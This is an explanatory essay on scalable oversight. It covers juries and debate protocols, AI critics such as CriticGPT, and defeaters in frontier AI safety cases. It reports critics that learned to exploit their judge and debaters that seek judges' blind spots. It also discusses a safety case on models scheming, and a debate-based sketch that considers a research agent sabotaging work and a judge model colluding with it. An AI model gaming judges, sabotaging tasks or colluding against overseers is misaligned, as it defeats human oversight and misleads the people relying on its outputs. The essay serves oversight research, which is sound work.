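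In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) discusses how to partly strengthen a protocol against such errors. He separates the structure of the full argument, such as when to consult people and whether to include counterarguments, from the interactive protocol that lets debaters skip most of it. Interactive protocols such as prover-estimator debate and sensitive debate can make a short debate agree with the full argument, but they can't correct mistakes in the full argument.

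Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as reported by Carro and colleagues, argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's average performance isn't enough, and that a protocol also has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer towards. They warn that a majority vote won't correct a bias that the judges share. They also ask how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate and whether people and AI models should serve together.

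The argument for a diverse jury is that a debater would have to find a question that most of the judges get wrong. Suppose each of three judges gets ten of 1,000 questions wrong. If they all get the same ten wrong, voting makes no difference. If their errors are independent, at least two judges would be wrong on only about 0.3 questions on average. But with a million possible questions and the same error rate, most of the jury would still be wrong on about 300, and a capable debater might find one.

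Different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

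Diversity made more difference when judges discussed a case. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who had been given true beliefs abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those given false beliefs switched to it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored the right answer. The judges in these mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement could have come from the models, the personas or both. The experiment also didn't test Voudouris and colleagues' worry that debaters will look for judges' blind spots, because its debaters had to argue for assigned statements.

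A few wrong verdicts can have a larger effect when models learn from them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, construct problems that a model could learn after d mistakes if the judge were always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d × k. With d = 20 and five wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 100 mistakes. When a model is given the correct answers instead, each error in those answers adds only about one mistake in the long run. Errors add more mistakes in debate because the model sees only the judge's verdict on each debate. These are worst cases, so they are consistent with the mathematics experiments in which models improved despite an unreliable judge.

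### Advocates who can hide facts but not invent them

Economists have studied a simpler situation, in which advocates can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can depend on such advocates.

Suppose a bridge has a safety rating from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely. An advocate who wants the bridge open can show the judge the rating or stay silent. A sophisticated judge reasons that an advocate with a 5 would show it, so silence means 4 or less. But then an advocate with a 4 would show that, and so on down, until silence can only mean 1. The advocate can't gain by hiding the rating, so the judge needs only one advocate to learn it.

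This requires the judge to know that the rating exists, that the advocate could have shown it, and what the advocate wants. A naive judge who hears nothing might assume an average rating of 3. The advocate would then show a 4 or 5 and hide a 1 or 2. An opponent who wants the bridge closed and also has the rating would show a 1 or 2, so if both stay silent, the rating is 3. The naive judge therefore always ends up with the right rating.

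Milgrom and Roberts prove that competition between advocates can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication in this way if the advocates' interests are opposed enough. Whenever the judge is about to make a wrong decision, at least one advocate must prefer the right one and be able to prove the facts that support it.

Their unsophisticated judge is naive only about the advocates' motives, and must still draw the right conclusion once all the facts are out. A judge who hears about the repainting and still thinks the other bridge's closure is bad news doesn't meet this condition, and more disclosure won't help.

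### Which replies should count?

Advocates also need enough time to present the facts. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), asked what rule a listener should follow when time is too short for that. In their example, two people argue about whether education has improved or declined in most of the world's capitals. One points out that it has declined in Bangkok. The other could show that it has improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City, but has time to mention only one city. Manila seems the best reply because it is closest to Bangkok, even though an improvement in Brussels would be just as informative about capitals in general.

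Their model shows why a listener might insist on a particular reply. Suppose there are only these five cities, each equally likely to have improved or declined, independently of the others. Both speakers know all the facts and can prove any of them. The first speaker argues that most of the cities have declined and names one that has, and the second can reply with one that has improved. The following rule, with the cities' names added to Glazer and Rubinstein's abstract version, makes as few mistakes as possible:

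| The first speaker names | The second speaker wins only by naming |
|---|---|
| Bangkok | Manila |
| Manila | Cairo or Mexico City |
| Cairo | Brussels |
| Brussels | Manila or Mexico City |
| Mexico City | Bangkok or Brussels |

The rule gives the right answer for 29 of the 32 possible combinations of improvements and declines. It fails when only Bangkok and Manila have declined, when only Cairo and Brussels have declined, and when only Manila and Brussels have improved.

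If every improvement counted as a good reply, the second speaker would win unless all five cities had declined, and the listener would be right in only 17 cases. If no reply counted, the first speaker would win unless all five had improved, and the listener would again be right in only 17. The first rule corresponds to a model that always yields to objections, and the second to a model that never does.

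The rule works because a reply also reveals what the speaker couldn't say. If the second speaker answers Bangkok with Brussels, the listener can infer that Manila has declined too, since the speaker could have won by naming Manila if it had improved. The listener now knows of two declines after hearing about only one decline and one improvement.

A single speaker can do nearly as well if allowed to name two cities. The listener could put Bangkok, Manila and Mexico City in one group and Cairo and Brussels in another, and accept the speaker's claim only if the speaker names two cities in the same group that have both declined. Any three cities include two from the same group, so the speaker can always prove a true claim. The listener is wrong only when exactly two cities have declined and both are in the same group, which happens in four of the 32 cases. Adding an opponent therefore reduces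 the errors only from four to three, and most of the benefit comes from choosing the right rule.

The listener in this model doesn't have to weigh the two facts, but must announce the rule in advance and stick to it, even when the facts seem evenly balanced. Someone also has to know beforehand which facts could come up and how much each one matters. In a debate about the bridge, nobody can list every possible objection in advance, so the judge would still have to decide whether a new one answers the argument.

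## When does an AI critic help a judge?

An AI critic can help a judge even when nobody can list the possible objections in advance. How much it helps depends heavily on how often it objects to answers without flaws.

### What false objections cost

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. A critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. That makes 80 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. The table compares this critic with two better ones, and shows how a judge would do by rejecting every flagged answer and accepting the rest:

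| Critic flags | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of flawed answers, 20% of sound ones | 80 | 180 | 31% | 80.0% |
| 100% of flawed answers, 20% of sound ones | 100 | 180 | 36% | 82.0% |
| 80% of flawed answers, 5% of sound ones | 80 | 45 | 64% | 93.5% |

A judge who ignored the critic and accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time, so a judge who completely trusted either of the first two critics would do worse. Raising fewer false alarms helps much more than catching every flaw, because sound answers outnumber flawed ones nine to one.

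The result also depends on how common flaws are. If half of the answers were flawed, 80% of the first critic's flags would be right, but if only 10 in 1,000 were flawed, about 4% would be right. A critic can therefore become less useful as the system it checks improves, even if the critic gets no worse.

A judge who can tell good objections from bad ones does much better. If the judge accepts 90% of the first critic's correct flags and 10% of its false ones, accuracy rises to 95.4%. But the judge has to examine 260 objections to reject 90 answers.

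Counting flags also gives a critic credit for being right for the wrong reason. Suppose a critic says a program fails on negative numbers, when it really fails on very large ones. The flag counts as correct because the program is flawed, but a careful judge would check the claim, find it false, and might then accept the program.

### OpenAI's early critics

In 2022, OpenAI researchers tested critics on short summaries of one aspect of a text. In an example from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a summary says that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it should mention that the setting is a video game. People looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques to draw on. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted to mislead readers.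 For these, the results were:

| | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The writer of each misleading summary decided which objections were valid. The share of valid ones hardly changed, but people raised more objections, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

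Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a poor answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. Explanation lagged behind recognition, and they found no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. This matters for oversight because a judge can't check an objection that the critic can't put into words.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. In one example, CriticGPT critiqued a function that should open files only inside a folder called "safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name, so it would also accept files in a folder called "safedir2". To create bugs with known answers, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle errors into code that ChatGPT had written and to record those errors.

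Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. But the models also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did it less often than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false or trivial claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

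predicted quality + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A higher *k* favours critiques with more objections. The researchers did not know which setting was best. The calculation above suggests that this depends on how common flaws are and how well the judge can dismiss false objections.

The main tests of CriticGPT used only code with a known bug. Such tests can measure how many false claims a critic makes alongside a true one, but not how often it would find fault with correct code. Another experiment comes closer to measuring that, using ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, reviewers who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. So the critic probably exposed many errors that the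 first reviewer had missed, but about three quarters of the time, reviewers did not agree that the problem it raised was serious. Some of the 24% may also be cases where a bad objection persuaded the reviewer.

### A critic that is free to agree

A critic that must object every time, like the models in the Counterexample Game, will raise false objections whenever the answer is good. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped this requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their proposer–critic debates, one copy of a model (the proposer) answers a question, and another copy (the critic) says whether it agrees and why. Both argue for two rounds, and then a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct.

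The researchers compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The proposer always argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one, which makes this a fairer comparison than the consultancies in many earlier experiments. The researchers also hid nothing from the judge. The questions were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

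The score is macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the same verdict. For the verdict "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A hit is an incorrect answer that the judge calls incorrect, a false alarm is a correct answer that the judge calls incorrect, and a miss is an incorrect answer that the judge calls correct. The F1 score for "correct" is calculated the same way with the labels swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

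In the example with 1,000 answers, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, with an F1 of 0.95 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.47. A judge who believes every flag from the first critic is right only 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.66. A higher macro-F1 therefore doesn't guarantee that more verdicts are right, especially when flawed answers are rare.

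The last two columns below show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
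| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because consultancy improved. The researchers consider the lower figure more reliable.

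In the three successful pairs, judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. The critics rarely invented faults, and most of their errors came from agreeing with a wrong answer. Letting critics agree probably helped, but the experiment didn't compare them with critics that were forced to object. The tasks also make it easy to raise objections that a judge can check. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and a critic of a puzzle solution can point to a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

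### Does the judge have to check?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must verify the critic's objections rather than accept and summarise them. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true in all five pairs, even where the critic didn't help.

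The first condition has more support than the second. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a judge that checked every objection perfectly would have gained little from it. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's, as we would expect if the judge had copied the critic's verdict. The records show that those judges did check the objections, but not that checking improved their scores. Pairing a strong critic with a judge that tends to summarise instead of checking, such as gpt-oss-20B, could test whether it does.

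Checking should matter much more when the critic has something to gain from a false objection, because a judge who simply copies the critic will do well only while the critic is honest. Nobody had trained these critics to win, but the critics in the mathematics experiment were rewarded for getting answers rejected and learned to exploit the judge.

Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A reply from the proposer is most useful for answering a false objection, and these critics raised few, so the result may not hold for a critic that objects to everything. On code, running two consultants instead of one didn't close the gap with debate, so debate's benefit doesn't seem to come just from more computation.

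Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The successful pairs also used the most capable models, and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so the researchers can't fully separate the critic's advantage from general ability. They tested only the judges' verdicts and did not train a model on them.

Even for code, the answer key can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues read debates about another coding benchmark and found places where its tests didn't match its instructions, so some objections may look false only because the key is wrong. Scientific papers have no answer key. The three experts who rated criticisms for *PaperCritic* agreed only moderately, so any estimate of how often a critic of papers raises false objections would depend on whose judgement we used. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could expose a hidden flaw in an experiment's design, but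 they haven't tested this.

### Defeaters in safety cases

Engineers already keep formal records of objections in some safety cases. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence behind the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for future systems.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed the Assurance 2.0 framework for writing assurance cases. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a finished case should record the defeaters it has answered, both undercutting and rebutting. The case must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. This standard resembles the defeasibility theory of knowledge, but engineers can apply the standard only to doubts that somebody has thought of.

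Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the framework to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One claim is that monitoring will detect every new kind of attack within a day, and a defeater is that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The analysts can deal with a defeater in several ways:

- They can refute it, and the claim is in good standing again.
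- They can find that it holds. The claim then becomes "unsupported", or "false" if the defeater is of the kind that the framework calls exact.
- They can accept it as a residual doubt if it is minor, after assessing the risk.

Until they settle the matter, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion. Keeping "unsupported" separate from "false" avoids the confusion in *DERELAB*'s scoring between "unknown" and "no". But one false defeater that nobody has time to answer can block a sound safety case. A developer in a hurry can also dismiss a serious defeater by calling it minor.

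Minor doubts add up too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that a fragment of the argument would need 99.3% confidence in each of its seven independent parts to reach 95% overall, and a full safety case has many more parts.

### Can models propose and judge defeaters?

Searching for defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have asked models to help. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two real safety cases, one about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one about a small drone's battery. They compared its suggestions with 123 defeaters that human analysts had identified. The model fully matched more than half of these, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15%.

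Many of the objections the model missed challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one claim was that the collider's protection system would respond correctly to the loss of a particular signal, and the analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor. The model looked for ways the claim could fail but didn't question its assumptions.

GPT-3.5 also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might run down its battery dodging obstacles such as birds, which do attack drones. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, such as those about budget constraints. The results give a rough idea of how many defeaters the model would catch, but Gohar and colleagues don't report what share of its suggestions were good, so we don't know how many false ones an analyst would have to read. Current models would probably catch more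 defeaters and suggest fewer false ones than GPT-3.5, which is very old.

People find it hard to agree about the quality of such suggestions. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 model-written defeaters. The experts scored each defeater for how specific and reasonable its description was of the flaw, its location and why it mattered. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. They agreed least about why the flaws in a car's cruise control mattered, where their ratings matched for 42 of 75 defeaters, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

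Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the ratings the experts agreed on, to make assessment more consistent. But the experts had rated only how well each defeater was expressed, not whether it was valid. A specific, well-argued worry about a failing sensor gets the top rating even if a second sensor makes the failure harmless.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini play various experts and estimate, over several rounds, the probability that each of eight defeaters would hold. The average estimate was 19% for one defeater and between 62% and 73% for the other seven, with little variation between runs. The method had done well on 100 forecasting questions, but those had definite outcomes. A defeater such as "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is almost certainly true because of the word "may". The safety case depends on whether enough attacks stay undisclosed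 for long enough to make the monitoring fail, and we can't learn that from the probability of the sentence.

### Who decides that a defeater has been answered?

Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they want them to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend that the team challenge its own argument first, then other people in the company, then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the opposing biases of the prosecution and the defence tend to cancel out. But a trial also has a judge, and their steps don't give anyone that role.

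Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million.

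The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of deaths or injuries, which rules out Knight Capital but not CrowdStrike. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Google DeepMind could reply that CrowdStrike was an accident, whereas a saboteur has to get past people who are trying to stop sabotage. But the accident is evidence that a disastrous change can slip through even when nobody has disguised it. I think the objection defeats the premise as stated. The conclusion loses that premise's support, but this doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

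An outside reviewer can raise such a defeater but can't make the developer answer it. The reviewers couldn't even establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model.

Better records would at least make a poor decision easier to find. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often leave out their reasons. It proposes a standard card that records who raised the defeater, why it matters, how the team dealt with it, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. On the card for the bridge inspector's faulty gauge, the team would write that the recalibration certificate had settled the matter. If someone later found that the certificate belonged to another gauge, they would know which defeater to reopen.

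A decision-maker can't make much use of records they don't understand, and they are less likely to understand them when AI writes the safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person who approves a system should have to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and should list what they don't understand. They designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

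The problem becomes circular if debate is itself the reason for trusting a system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. The company would train the agent through debate and then defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to debate well.
2. An agent that debates well gives wrong answers only rarely.
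3. Continued training keeps errors rare while the agent is in use.
4. A small number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim depends on judges who usually reward the truth, and the sketch lists several defeaters for it. A debater could change the meaning of a word partway through an argument, and a judge who saw only the final sub-claim would miss the switch. Good human judgement in mathematics, where researchers can check it, may not carry over to subjects where they can't. The judge used in training would be a model that imitates people, and it might misrepresent their judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for some claims blank, including the stability assumption that their protection against obfuscated arguments requires. They say nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

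Before anyone used a research paper by the agent, the company would hold several debates about it and reject the paper if it lost even one. If the company held ten debates, each with an independent 10% chance of rejecting a sound paper, only about 35% of sound papers would pass. A flawed paper with a 30% chance of passing each debate would almost never pass all ten, but a paper whose flaw the judge consistently fails to recognise could.
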